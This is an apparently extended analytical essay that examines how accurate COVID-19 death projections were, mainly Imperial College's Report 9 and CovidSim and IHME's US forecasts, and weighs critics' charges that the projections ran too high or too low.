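| *Recorded deaths by 26 March 2021* | *13,496* |

In May 2020 Imperial tweeted that Ferguson and his team "never estimated 40,000 or 100,000 Swedish deaths". The tweet was misleading at best, because the team had published figures of up to 42,473 and 90,157 six weeks earlier.

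Van Basshuysen and White go too far when they reply that *Report 12*'s numbers are no evidence about *Report 9* because the two reports used different models. *Report 12*'s model tracks the sizes of large groups instead of simulating individuals, but Imperial had itself pointed out that the two models nearly agreed, projecting 490,000 and 510,000 British deaths if there was no response. Critics may therefore fairly hold the team to its Swedish figures, whichever model produced them.

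The conclusion to draw from those figures depends on which row describes Sweden. The no-response row doesn't, since the government closed universities and upper secondary schools and asked people to keep apart. The Daily Economy prefers the second row, where the projection was more than double the actual toll, and labels it "lockdowns". That label is wrong, because the same article separately describes the suppression scenario as a severe lockdown.

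Johan Giesecke, Sweden's former state epidemiologist and a critic of Imperial, gave MPs a reason to compare Sweden with Imperial's suppression scenario. He said that contacts in Sweden had fallen by 70% in mid-March "just by the Government saying, 'Please do like this.'" That is close to the 75% fall in the scenario, and Sweden's 13,496 deaths in the first year are close to the 14,518 it projected. The match is probably partly luck, because Imperial's scenario held contacts down for a year or more, whereas over half of Sweden's deaths that year came in a second wave after September.

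If a scenario is defined by how people behave, Sweden's outcome does not count against Imperial's projections. If it is defined by what the government orders, Imperial overestimated the deaths that would follow from a mostly voluntary policy, probably by a factor of two or more. The second definition is more useful to ministers, because they can choose the orders but not the behaviour. This seems to me the critics' best point, and it does not depend on the Uppsala figure.

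Britain still might not have been able to copy Sweden. Experts quoted by Mahase thought that Sweden should be compared with its Nordic neighbours and that its policies might not work elsewhere. Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021), a group that included Ferguson, counted both Sweden and the UK among the worst in Europe for COVID-19 deaths per head. In *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden*, Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues (2023) argue instead that recommendations worked about as well in Sweden as stringent laws did in comparable countries. Several of them worked at the agency that ran the policy.

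The Daily Economy's other examples are weaker. Imperial's distancing scenario projected 93,712 deaths in Taiwan, which had recorded 10 a year later. The virus had barely spread there, so Taiwan cannot show how many people a large epidemic would have killed. It does show that Imperial's scenarios left out the option of stopping a large epidemic from starting.

### The code

The critics' best quotation about the program came from Ferguson himself. In March 2020 he described it on Twitter as thousands of lines of undocumented code in the programming language C, which he had written more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. Imperial released the code in late April, after outside programmers had helped tidy it, so the public never saw the exact version that produced *Report 9*.

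Software engineers who read the model's code objected that its age and poor documentation made it hard for outsiders to check. They also found that it did not always give the same answer twice. Winsberg and colleagues complained that it could produce "significantly different estimates even with the same parameters inputted", and Ross Clark wrote in The Spectator that people who tried to replicate the model had struggled.

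Some of this variation is deliberate. Whether a simulated commuter infects a colleague depends on a random draw, so modellers run the simulation many times and average the results. To repeat one run exactly, they enter the same "seed", a number that fixes the sequence of draws. With some settings, CovidSim gave different results from the same seed, which is a fault because it makes other mistakes harder to find. It does much less harm to an average over many runs, as long as the differences are random.

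In June, MPs asked Ferguson how anyone had checked his papers before they went to SAGE. He said people were finishing work at 2 am, and they checked results by comparing those of groups working independently. This is a reasonable way to catch coding errors, since separate teams are unlikely to make the same one, but it works poorly for catching a bad input that all the teams share. In early 2020, most of them depended on the same data from Wuhan.

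In June 2020, Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist who runs a scheme for testing published code, reran the public version of the model. He reproduced the main results of *Report 9*, with most differences below 5%, which made it hard to argue that software bugs had produced the numbers.

The critics have a stronger case on the inputs. In a 2021 sensitivity study, Edeling and colleagues traced half of the variation in CovidSim's results to three inputs. They also found that the program magnified uncertainty about its inputs by up to 300%. Roughly, inputs that are uncertain by 10% can leave the death count uncertain by 30%, and in March 2020 many of the inputs were far more uncertain than that.

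This criticism is serious, but it doesn't imply alarmism, because a wide margin of error means the projections could have been too low as well as too high. Van Basshuysen and White cite an earlier version of the same study as evidence that the model was robust enough for the report's main claims. Both readings can be right, because the study undermines any precise total for a given set of restrictions, but the gap between 510,000 deaths and the suppression totals is so wide that it would remain even with considerable error. The 510,000 figure hardly depends on the code, as the hand calculation showed.

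### Earlier outbreaks

Ferguson has advised the British government on epidemics since the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, so critics had two decades of his work to search for mistakes. Winsberg and colleagues wrote that he "has often overestimated disease dangers" and gave two examples.

One was BSE, or mad cow disease, which causes a fatal brain disease in people called variant CJD. They said Ferguson's group had predicted about 136,000 deaths, when fewer than 200 people died. Van Basshuysen and White traced the number to a paper from 2000 that Ferguson co-wrote. It found that deaths so far were "consistent with between 63 and 136,000 cases", depending on factors such as how long the disease takes to appear. A figure of 150,000 also circulates. It comes from a 2002 paper by the group, which estimated 50 to 50,000 future deaths from infected cattle. The paper raised only the upper end, to 150,000,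 for a worst case in which the disease had also spread to sheep.

Critics of both papers quote only the top of each range. The actual toll fell near the bottom of the first paper's range, but this is weak evidence that the projection was accurate. The top of that range was more than 2,000 times the bottom, so almost any outcome would have fallen within it, and a minister could have used it to justify nearly any decision.

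The other example was bird flu. Winsberg and colleagues say Ferguson told the BBC that it could kill between 5 million and 150 million people, and that it killed about 300. In the Guardian article they cite, that range comes from David Nabarro, a United Nations official. Ferguson said in the same article that a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 might kill up to 200 million people in today's larger population. His estimate was also conditional, and the condition was never met because bird flu did not start to spread easily between people.

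Winsberg and colleagues also say that epidemiologists lean towards predicting too many deaths because they suffer more for predicting too few. This motive is plausible, but van Basshuysen and White found that the papers cited for it explain early overestimates differently. Doctors notice the sickest patients first, so a new disease looks deadlier than it is until someone counts the mild cases. Giesecke told MPs much the same, without mentioning motives: "We almost always overestimate the severity of a new disease."

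That seems right as a general rule, and it would have been a good reason to distrust the 3.4%. But Imperial had already tried to correct for missed cases. When Giesecke called *Report 9* "not very good" in an April 2020 interview, Ferguson kept his estimate of the British fatality ratio at 0.8% to 0.9%, according to UnHerd's *Imperial's Prof Neil Ferguson responds to the Swedish critique*.

In early April 2020 IHME projected about 66,000 UK deaths by August, more than three times the total Vallance had hoped for. British modellers objected, and within days IHME cut the figure to about 37,000. By 10 June the official count had passed 40,000, and Ferguson expected about 50,000 for the first wave. The first projection was therefore too high and its replacement too low. Curves fitted before the peak tend to behave this way, and it looks more like instability than a bias towards bad news. Van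 Basshuysen and White concede that if governments had relied only on models like IHME's, the case against lockdowns might have been much stronger.

### Which charges survive

The criticism about track record mostly fails because it relies on quoting upper limits without the rest of the range and on statements made by someone else. The claim that bad code produced the projection of 510,000 deaths also fails. However, the code was not good enough for a decision of this size, and the projected totals under suppression were much less certain than they looked in print.

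Sweden's outcome disproved the Uppsala projection, which Imperial did not make. But Imperial's own figures for Sweden also overstated what would happen under a mostly voluntary policy, and the team should have acknowledged those figures when critics asked.

The main inputs to the headline figure were not inflated, and the projection for intensive care was close to what happened. The critics are right that the public debate gave far too much weight to a scenario nobody expected, and that governments restricted people's lives on this scale without a comparable estimate of the harm the restrictions would do. An emergency can excuse the lack of an estimate for a few weeks, but it is a weaker excuse after that.

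## The case that the projections were too low

Other critics argued that the projections politicians heard were too low. Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that British deaths were unlikely to exceed about 20,000, but by 10 June the official count was above 40,000. For much of April, IHME projected between 60,000 and 70,000 American deaths by August. The country passed 60,000 before the end of April.

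### Why British deaths passed 20,000

When Ferguson returned to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 10 June, Greg Clark reminded him of the March figure and asked, "What went wrong?" Ferguson answered that far more people had brought the virus into Britain than anyone knew, and that it had then spread through care homes.

He thought that 1,500 to 2,000 infections had probably arrived from Italy and Spain in the first two weeks of March. Both countries had large epidemics before they realised it, so British officials were not checking travellers from there. His team had estimated that border checks missed two thirds of imported cases, but by June he put the share at about 90%.

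If border checks miss two thirds of cases, the true number is three times the number found, and if they miss 90%, it is ten times. The same number of detected cases therefore meant about 3.3 times as many imported infections as the team had thought. Ferguson now believed that the epidemic had doubled every 3.3 days at its fastest. At that rate it takes just under six days to grow 3.3-fold, so Britain could have been nearly a week further into its epidemic than the modellers realised. This is only a rough guide to the error in *Report 9*, which set its starting point from recorded deaths, not border checks.

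The modellers also underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. In March, Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine both put their central estimate of the doubling time at about 4.3 days. Over the three weeks between infection and death, infections grow about 30-fold at that pace, but about 80-fold if they double every 3.3 days. Anyone who used the slower pace to estimate current infections from the day's deaths would have underestimated them by more than half.

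Ferguson said that roughly half of the deaths were related to care homes, where infection rates were probably four times those in the general population. His team had assumed that the homes would be shielded, as government policy intended. They had not anticipated that staff at larger homes often worked in more than one home and carried the virus between them. Matt Keeling recalled that in about late March the modellers did not know how many people lived in care homes.

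Care homes explain much, but not all, of the gap. Suppose that 20,000 of the first 40,000 deaths were linked to care homes. If infection had been only as common there as elsewhere, those 20,000 deaths would have been about 5,000, and the total about 25,000. Ferguson expected about 50,000 deaths by the end of the first wave, and reducing that figure in the same proportion gives about 31,000.

Ferguson told the committee that he and two colleagues had raised the danger to care homes at SAGE meetings in February and early March, and that only extensive testing could have kept the virus out. Graham Stringer, an MP on the committee, pointed out that an outbreak in Washington State had already shown what the virus did in care homes. Keeling conceded that the modellers should perhaps have been "jumping up and down" about it, but said they had been preoccupied with hospitals. They understandably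 left out something they had no data on. But anyone who tells MPs that deaths are unlikely to exceed some number is also making a judgement about what the model leaves out, and shielding that depended on scarce tests was a weak basis for that judgement.

### What the suppression table supported

The 20,000 figure looked optimistic even leaving aside care homes. *Report 9* projected deaths below that level under suppression only if distancing began early. With distancing triggered at 300 or 400 new intensive-care cases a week, every projected total was above 20,000, and Britain had passed both levels before lockdown.

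The totals also stop at an R0 of 2.6, below the value of about 3 that Ferguson gave MPs on 25 March. With a trigger of 400, each increase of 0.2 in R0 raises deaths by roughly a fifth to a quarter, so raising R0 from 2.6 to 3 would increase deaths from 48,000 to about 70,000. This extrapolation is crude, and probably too high for Britain's lockdown, which was stricter than the modelled measures. Even so, by the day of the hearing the table implied a toll well above 20,000.

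### The effect of locking down a week earlier

Ferguson also told the committee on 10 June that locking down a week earlier would have cut the final death toll "by at least a half". The simplest check uses the doubling time. If infections double every T days, they grow by a factor of 2^(7/T) in a week. If the whole epidemic had stopped growing a week sooner and then declined in the same way, deaths would have been lower by that factor.

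| Doubling time | Growth in seven days | Reduction in deaths | First-wave deaths, instead of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 3.4-fold | 70% | 15,000 |
| 3.3 days | 4.4-fold | 77% | 11,500 |
| 3 days | 5-fold | 80% | 10,000 |

These reductions are a rough upper limit, because the calculation assumes the virus was spreading unchecked until 23 March. The milder measures of the previous week had probably slowed growth already. An earlier lockdown would also have helped care homes less, because the virus kept spreading there after the rest of the country shut down. Some of the people it saved in the spring could have died in a later wave, depending on what the government did next.

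Ferguson's "at least a half" allows for much of this, because it requires only one doubling in the week instead of about two. The UK's public inquiry later cited a similar effect, about 23,000 fewer deaths in England.

Keeling and Nicholas Davies, a modeller at the London School, agreed that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives. But Keeling thought it would have been very hard to lock down more than a week sooner. He said the early assumption that people would tolerate a lockdown for only four or five weeks was "blatantly not true". Mark Woolhouse, who had appeared earlier that day, would not name a best date without knowing how strict the lockdown would be, how long it would last and what would follow it.

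Better projections probably would not have brought lockdown forward by the whole week. Imperial and the London School had presented their results a little over nine days before it began. Ferguson said advisers understood that even a four-day doubling time required rapid action.

### IHME's changing totals

IHME published new American totals every few days. Its early updates are available on Manchester Ink Link, a New Hampshire news site that reprinted them. The 8 April figure comes from CNN's *US coronavirus predictions are shifting. Here's why* (2020), and KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* gives the interval for 13 April. The other April and May figures are from IHME's releases of 5 April, 17 April and 4 May 2020 and its *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (2020).

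The forecasts eventually ran to 4 August. The United States had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, and about 156,000 by 4 August.

| Date of estimate | Central estimate | 95% interval | Does it contain 156,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 | Yes |
| 2 April | 93,531 | 39,966 to 177,866 | Yes |
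| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 | No |
| 8 April | 60,415 | Not given by CNN | – |
| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188 to 175,965 | Yes |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 | No |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | Yes |
| 10 May | 137,184 | 102,783 to 223,489 | Yes |

Every central estimate was too low, and those from before May were too low by at least 60,000 deaths. The first interval barely contained the outcome, and the narrower interval of 5 April missed it. The interval for 13 April was wider again and contained the outcome, but the one IHME published four days later was too narrow to do so.

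Scoring the March and April estimates this way is not entirely fair, because they assumed strict distancing until the end of May. In *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021), the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, who has written papers with IHME's director, argues that the estimate of about 60,000 deaths was a conditional projection that the real death toll cannot refute. He points out that the condition appeared in the heading of the model's website, and that much of the country never met it. He concedes that IHME's own staff talked as if they were forecasting.

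That defence does not explain the errors of late April. On 17 April IHME projected 60,308 deaths by August. KFF Health News' *U.S. Death Total Climbs Past 60,000* reported that the country passed 60,000 only twelve days later. Most of the people who died in those twelve days had caught the virus before 17 April, so a failure to distance after that date could not explain their deaths. New York City had just started reporting presumptive deaths as well as confirmed ones, which may explain part of the difference.

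IHME raised its estimate of US deaths to 72,433 around the start of May. By 4 May, Johns Hopkins University had counted more than 68,000, according to GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection*. The estimate therefore allowed for fewer than 4,500 more deaths over the next three months. The BMJ reported that about 1,900 Americans were dying each day. At that rate, deaths would pass IHME's estimate in less than three days.

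Senior officials had by then repeated the low figures in public. Fauci said on NBC that the toll would probably be closer to 60,000, and Trump said he hoped it would be lower still. Some critics think the low figures emboldened leaders who wanted to reopen their states, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*. Nobody has shown that any governor reopened a state because of the model, and many governors wanted to reopen anyway.

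IHME used its projections to advise states on when to relax distancing. On 17 April it said that Vermont, West Virginia, Montana and Hawaii might be able to relax some measures from 4 May if they had strong testing and contact tracing. It calculated such dates by projecting when infections would fall below one per million people, so a model in which the epidemic declined too quickly would make them too early. On 4 May, IHME published a projection of national deaths more than twice as high as the one that had accompanied this advice.

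### Why the curve came down too fast

IHME's symmetrical curve showed US deaths falling below ten a day by early June. The actual death toll rose from about 107,000 at the end of May to more than 125,000 on 1 July, or roughly 600 deaths a day. Reopening contributed to those deaths, but the curve could not have shown a slow decline even if every state had stayed shut.

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) had warned about this in mid-April in *Caution Warranted*. They compared the method to Farr's law, an old rule of thumb that epidemics rise and fall along a bell curve. They thought it optimistic to rely on places that had already flattened their curves. China had imposed stricter measures than other countries after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early, but American states had done neither.

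They also objected to reading the top of the interval as a worst case. The model implied that fewer than 5% of Americans would catch the virus. If more did, deaths could exceed the upper limit.

In New York, for example, IHME projected 10,243 deaths on 27 March, with an upper limit of 26,444. Three days later it raised the estimate by half, to 15,546, but lowered the upper limit to 22,255. On 4 May it projected 32,132 deaths, with a lower limit of 29,248, which was above both earlier upper limits.

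### Intervals that were too narrow

*Projections for first-wave COVID-19 deaths across the US* (Woody, Tec and colleagues, 2020) traced part of the problem to a statistical error. IHME had fitted its curve to cumulative deaths and treated each day's error as independent of the previous day's. But each cumulative total includes all earlier deaths, so a state that is 100 deaths above the curve on Monday will probably be about 100 above it on Tuesday too, and the second reading adds little new evidence. Treating the two readings as independent produces uncertainty intervals that are too narrow.

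Woody and colleagues fitted a similar bell-shaped curve to daily deaths instead, and added mobile phone data on how much people moved. Over two weeks, their average error was 13.2 deaths a day per state, against 22.8 for IHME, and 98% of the actual figures fell inside their 95% intervals. They were testing their own model against a rival, but the result suggests a bell curve can work over short periods. They refused to project more than two or three weeks ahead.

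The simplest test of a forecast interval is how often it contains the next day's deaths. A 95% interval should miss about one time in 20. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found that between 30 March and 2 April, actual deaths fell outside IHME's next-day intervals in 51% to 76% of states. A failure to keep distancing in place can't explain these misses, because people who die the next day caught the virus weeks earlier.

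These misses went in both directions. On 30 March, deaths were below the interval in 47% of states and above it in 26%. The next day, they were below it in 16% and above it in 51%. The early model's next-day predictions were therefore overconfident, but not consistently too low. From 17 April until the end of the month, they did tend to be too low.

In April the intervals for daily deaths got wider, and the counts for 74% to 100% of states fell inside them. Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central predictions, so the better score came from the wider intervals. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, saw the same pattern in New York. In late March, deaths fell outside the intervals in 45.7% of their comparisons with predictions made up to two weeks ahead. The next month, deaths fell inside in 74% of comparisons, but the intervals spanned 300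 to 2,000 deaths a day, which is too wide to be of much use to a hospital.

When IHME switched to intervals based on past errors, the interval for deaths on the peak day widened, but the interval for the national death total narrowed. The upper limit went from 3.4 to 6 times the lower limit for peak-day deaths, and from 4.5 to 2.8 times for total deaths, according to IHME's update of 5 April, which Manchester Ink Link reprinted in *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*.

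A projected death total can be more certain than the projection for any single day if the daily errors are unrelated, because overestimates then offset underestimates. But if deaths decline more slowly than the curve allows, the projections will be too low day after day and in state after state. This happened later in April, which suggests that the narrower range for the total was unjustified.

A forecast that was too low for deaths could still be too high for other quantities. IHME's early forecasts greatly overestimated the number of intensive-care beds New York would need, then underestimated it from the third week of April. Chin and colleagues suggest that high expectations did harm, because New York discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes to free hospital beds. IHME's forecasts almost certainly did not cause that decision, since the state's directive is dated 25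 March and IHME published its first estimates the next day.

### IHME's replies and its new model

On 2 April IHME published a comparison of its first week's forecasts with actual deaths and said the national figures matched closely. The forecasts for individual states were poor, but their errors went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out in the national total, so the national comparison would not have reassured a governor planning for one state.

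Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, told reporters in mid-April that the changes in its projections were "well within the uncertainty bounds". That was true of the April revisions to the national total. The claim became harder to defend on 4 May, when IHME raised the lower limit to 95,092, well above its central estimate of a few days before.

Christopher Murray, IHME's director, replied to critics on 17 April that a forecast is only as accurate as its data, and that IHME would refine its figures as the data improved. Better data did improve the estimates of hospital demand, but it could not fix a curve of the wrong shape. IHME had first assumed 11.1 hospital admissions for every death, based on only 46 deaths, and cut this to 7.1 once it had much larger samples.

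Critics at the time disagreed about which way the model was wrong. Marc Lipsitch and some others feared that its death figures were too low. Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, worried instead that it had "overshot", citing a fall from 240,000 deaths to fewer than 70,000, and that the government would take credit for the difference. But the 240,000 was the top of the White House range, and IHME's upper limits had never been that high.

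On 4 May, IHME combined its existing curve with a transmission model, so its model could now represent a resurgence after states lifted restrictions. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME had earlier criticised such models for assuming that everyone mixes at random, which led them to predict millions of American deaths.

Murray attributed the higher total to people moving around more and to 31 states easing restrictions by 11 May. IHME's fuller explanation, reprinted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Modeling* (2020), also credited changes to the death model. The European projections support this, because they rose on the same day even though IHME had not yet applied the new transmission model to Europe. The UK projection rose from 27,100 deaths to 40,555, and those for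 Italy, France, Spain and Germany rose by 10% to 23%. So at least some of the American increase probably came from correcting earlier mistakes, not from reopening.

The new model's next-day intervals were even narrower and contained the actual deaths in only 45% of states on 2 May. On 4 May, deaths in 71% of states fell below its three-day-ahead intervals. The model was therefore predicting too many deaths for that week, although its total for August was still about 20,000 too low. IHME replaced it later in May.

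## Whether the projections were right for the conditions they stated

Defenders of the projections argue that they should be judged by the conditions they stated. Imperial projected 510,000 deaths in Britain if the government imposed no restrictions and people did not change their behaviour. Britain did impose restrictions and people did change their behaviour, so a first-wave toll of about a tenth of that figure does not show that the projection was wrong. Schroeder defended IHME's figure of 60,000 American deaths in the same way.

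### Warnings that change behaviour

The projection may even have helped prevent the condition it stated. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) describe how *Report 9* could have changed the epidemic it modelled by influencing scientific advisers, ministers and the public.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has given an account of how the advice from SAGE changed. SAGE began by listing what various measures might achieve, without recommending a goal. By 9 March it was recommending mitigation but leaving the choice of measures open. On 18 March, two days after it first discussed Imperial's paper, it advised that schools had to close. Birch suggests that Imperial's chart, which showed demand for intensive care rising far above capacity, may have first shown some members how large the shortfall would be.

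Ministers adopted most of Imperial's measures within days. Van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's effect on the public is more speculative. People in many places cut their contacts before any government told them to, but they may have been reacting to news of rising deaths rather than to a model.

A self-defeating prediction fails because people hear it and act on it. If a forecast of heavy holiday traffic keeps enough drivers at home, the roads stay clear and the forecast is wrong. A conditional projection can't fail in quite this way. Publishing it may lower P(C), the chance that the condition holds, but doesn't change P(D | C), the chance of the projected outcome if the condition holds. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare it to a doctor's warning that a patient will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking and drinking. The doctor was not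 mistaken if the patient gives up both and lives.

This defence is weaker for the suppression projections, which depended on how far people would cut their contacts under each policy. A frightened public may cut them further than expected. Ferguson told peers that contacts outside the home had fallen by about 85%, when the modellers had assumed 75%. Publicity about the projections could explain part of that difference. If so, it changed how people behaved and made the projection for the policy Britain followed less accurate.

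Van Basshuysen and colleagues also think a model deserves some credit if it changes an epidemic for the better. They call building a model with that aim "wishful modelling" and say modellers should never do it. A useful warning can still be inaccurate, so this credit is not evidence that 510,000 was the right number.

### Could this excuse any figure?

If Imperial had projected 5 million British deaths, the team could still have cited the lockdown to explain why they did not occur, just as its defenders do now. Because this defence works equally well for any number, it is not evidence for the one Imperial projected.

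But some parts of a projection can be checked even if its condition never occurs. In a country of 65 million people, 5 million deaths would require an infection fatality rate of at least 7.7%, even if everyone caught the virus, and antibody surveys rule that out. Researchers can also check the scenario closest to what happened and try to estimate by other means what would have happened without restrictions.

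For the closest scenario, it helps to split the gap between a projection and the outcome into two parts:

observed − published projection = (observed − model's projection for the actual conditions) + (model's projection for the actual conditions − published projection)

The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the effect of running it with conditions that did not occur. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) suggests separating the two by rerunning the model with the actual conditions.

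Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) scored the hub's conditional projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. The hub released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, usually with four scenarios each. They excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over, then kept only the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination rates and variants were closest to what happened, which left 31% of the original projections. For these, the hub's combined 95% intervals contained about 79% of the actual figures, while a typical single model's intervals contained about 40%.

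So conditional projections can be scored, and most of these models were overconfident even when their conditions were roughly met. New variants also invalidated the conditions in the hub's scenarios after an average of 22 weeks, whereas Imperial's suppression runs covered 104 weeks.

According to *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, two models can be equally accurate for conditions that occurred but differ greatly in accuracy for conditions that did not. A good match with Britain under lockdown would therefore be weak evidence for the projection of 510,000 deaths without control measures.

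Newer methods have the same limit. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) tested its model on the autumn 2020 wave, giving it the policies that governments went on to adopt but not the later hospital admissions. From 13 starting dates, the model reproduced the main turning points, but its longest-range projections tended to overstate how much the policies would reduce admissions. The paper states that this result does not show that its projections for other policies are correct.

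### The fatality ratio and R0

Imperial's IFR of 0.9% has held up well and is in the middle of the plausible range. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* reports that about 5% of the British population, or roughly 3.3 million people, had antibodies to the virus by June 2020. Dividing the official count of about 40,000 deaths by 3.3 million gives 1.2%. The surveys may have missed some infections, because not everyone who has had the virus carries the antibodies being tested for. If 10% had actually been infected, the ratio would be 0.6%. This calculation is also a poor guide to the risk in an epidemic that reached the whole population evenly, because many of the deaths were in care homes.

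Surveys abroad gave similar results. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) estimated infections in 11 countries from deaths and an assumed IFR. Its estimates closely matched antibody surveys in Spain, Denmark and Austria. If the assumed IFR had been badly wrong, the surveys would have found far more or far fewer people with antibodies than estimated.

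Imperial's R0 of 2.4 was too low. Flaxman and colleagues estimated an average starting value of 3.8 in the 11 countries, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.6. In the independent rerun of CovidSim, values between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted British deaths best.

This error mattered much less for the no-response total than for the suppression totals. If everybody had caught the virus, instead of 81%, deaths would have been 510,000 ÷ 0.81, or about 630,000, so even a very high R0 would have raised the total by less than a quarter. The projection was somewhat too low for its stated condition on this count.

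### How much people differ

A more serious criticism is that the projections were too high. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues that the models used to advise the government left out most of the variation between individuals. People who meet many others, or who catch the virus more easily, tend to be infected first. Once they are immune, the virus has to spread among people who are harder to infect, so the epidemic slows sooner than it would in a population of identical people.

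Their formula for the share x of the population infected by the end of an epidemic is:

x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1) × R0 × x]^(−1/(λ − 1))

Here λ measures how much people vary. A value of 1 means no variation, and as λ approaches 1, the formula becomes the one used earlier to check the 510,000 figure. Wood and colleagues say that the age differences in the British government's models correspond to a λ of about 1.2. With an R0 of 2.4, the formula then gives 80% infected, close to CovidSim's 81%.

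They cite an estimate of 2.9 for England and Scotland, which lowers the share infected to 44%. If deaths fall in proportion, the projected 510,000 deaths become about 280,000. Also using the higher R0 of 3.5 gives 56% infected and about 350,000 deaths.

CovidSim let people differ greatly in how infectious they were, but random differences in infectiousness hardly change the total number of infections. That total depends more on variation in how likely people are to catch the virus or how many others they meet.

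The size of this correction is hard to estimate. An epidemic may slow early because people vary or because they have become more careful, and the death counts look much the same either way. An estimate of λ from real epidemics may therefore include some of the effect of caution. But Wood and colleagues are right that leaving out variation between people biases the results upward. This bias is the best reason to think that 510,000 was too high even for an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour.

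### Britain and the nearest suppression scenarios

Britain's policy in late March 2020 most resembled the suppression runs with all four measures and a trigger of 300 or 400 new intensive-care cases a week. Ferguson and colleagues projected 34,000 to 39,000 deaths for those runs at an R0 of 2.4, and 40,000 to 48,000 at 2.6. The official count passed 40,000 by 10 June, and Ferguson expected about 50,000 deaths for the first wave.

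The table's projected total covers two years, but Britain nearly reached it in about three months. The official death count passed 150,000 in January 2022, before the two years were over.

The projected two-year totals cannot be checked against what happened, because the conditions changed long before the two years were up. British ministers lifted most restrictions in the summer of 2020 and decided case by case when to bring them back, rather than by the simulation's automatic trigger. By the end of the year, a more transmissible variant was spreading and vaccination had just begun.

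Even the match with the first wave was partly luck. The stricter lockdown should have kept deaths below the projection, while the higher R0, undetected imported infections and care home outbreaks pushed them up, so the errors partly cancelled out. The table correctly projected that suppression would keep first-wave deaths to tens of thousands instead of hundreds of thousands, but the close match is not evidence that it was more accurate than that.

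The rerun of CovidSim is closer to a proper test. The researchers set up the simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, applied all four measures for 91 days and compared the results for several values of R0 with the death data. With R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, the model matched the first wave well.

The University of Edinburgh, where the researchers work, announced in *Simulation model reveals new information on the spread of Covid-19* that the results verified the original model's predictions as accurate. This is a stronger claim than the paper makes. The good fit required a higher R0 and an earlier start to the epidemic than *Report 9* had used, and the researchers could choose these values because they already had the data on deaths. They also acknowledged that changing other inputs might have worked as well. In the best-fitting runs, about 10% of the population had been infected,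 whereas surveys had found about 5%. The rerun shows that the model could reproduce the first wave with better inputs, but it doesn't show that the model predicted the wave.

In the suppression table, deaths nearly quadruple without school and university closures. This difference is one of the largest in the table, but it now looks doubtful. In 2025, *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* compared the epidemics of 74 countries with simulations in which schools stayed open. Its median estimates were that closures reduced deaths by 73% in Thailand but increased them by 7% in the UK. These figures also come from a model and cover 2020 to 2022, so they do not directly contradict the table, but they support Ferguson's later view that his team had overrated school closures.

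What happened in Britain was fairly close to the simulated runs in which restrictions ended after five months. Ferguson and colleagues had warned in March that transmission would "quickly rebound". Britain relaxed its restrictions over the summer, and a second wave began in the autumn, as in the simulation.

### Why 1.1 million American deaths do not vindicate Imperial

By early 2023, the official American death toll had passed 1.1 million. Imperial had projected 1.1 to 1.2 million American deaths with mitigation, but the similar totals don't by themselves show that the projection was right.

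But that projection described a single, fairly short epidemic of the original virus, with a few months of restrictions and no vaccine. Nearly all the deaths would have come in 2020. By the end of that year, the United States had recorded about 350,000 deaths, less than a third of the projected number.

Most of the other deaths came over the next two years. Vaccines prevented many deaths, but new variants infected more people, including some who had already had the virus, and deaths kept adding up as the epidemic went on. The total would have been different if vaccines had arrived six months later or the Delta variant had never appeared. Imperial modelled none of this, so the total ended up near the projection by coincidence.

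For the same reason, the 350,000 deaths in 2020 do not prove that the mitigation figure was too high. Many states closed schools and businesses, and kept some restrictions for much longer than three months. Both the policy and the epidemic differed from those Imperial had described.

### The 3.1 million deaths averted

The best-known estimate of what would have happened without restrictions also came from Imperial. Flaxman and colleagues, including Ferguson, estimated that restrictions had prevented 3.1 million deaths (interval 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020.

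Their model works backwards from deaths to infections, and from infections to R. It lets R change only when a government introduces a measure. For the alternative history, the researchers kept R at its starting level until 4 May, then subtracted the main model's deaths from those in that simulation.

A hand calculation gives the infection fatality rate implied by the simulation without restrictions. The 11 countries had 375 million inhabitants and about 129,000 reported deaths, so the simulation must have produced roughly 3.2 million deaths. With R held at 3.8, the final-size formula gives 97.5% of people infected, or 366 million. Dividing deaths by infections gives a fatality rate of about 0.88%.

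The estimate effectively assumes that almost everyone gets infected and applies an IFR of about 0.9%. *Report 9* used the same calculation to get 510,000 deaths, but with a smaller population and a lower R0. Both assume unchanged behaviour, so the estimate is not an independent check on *Report 9*.

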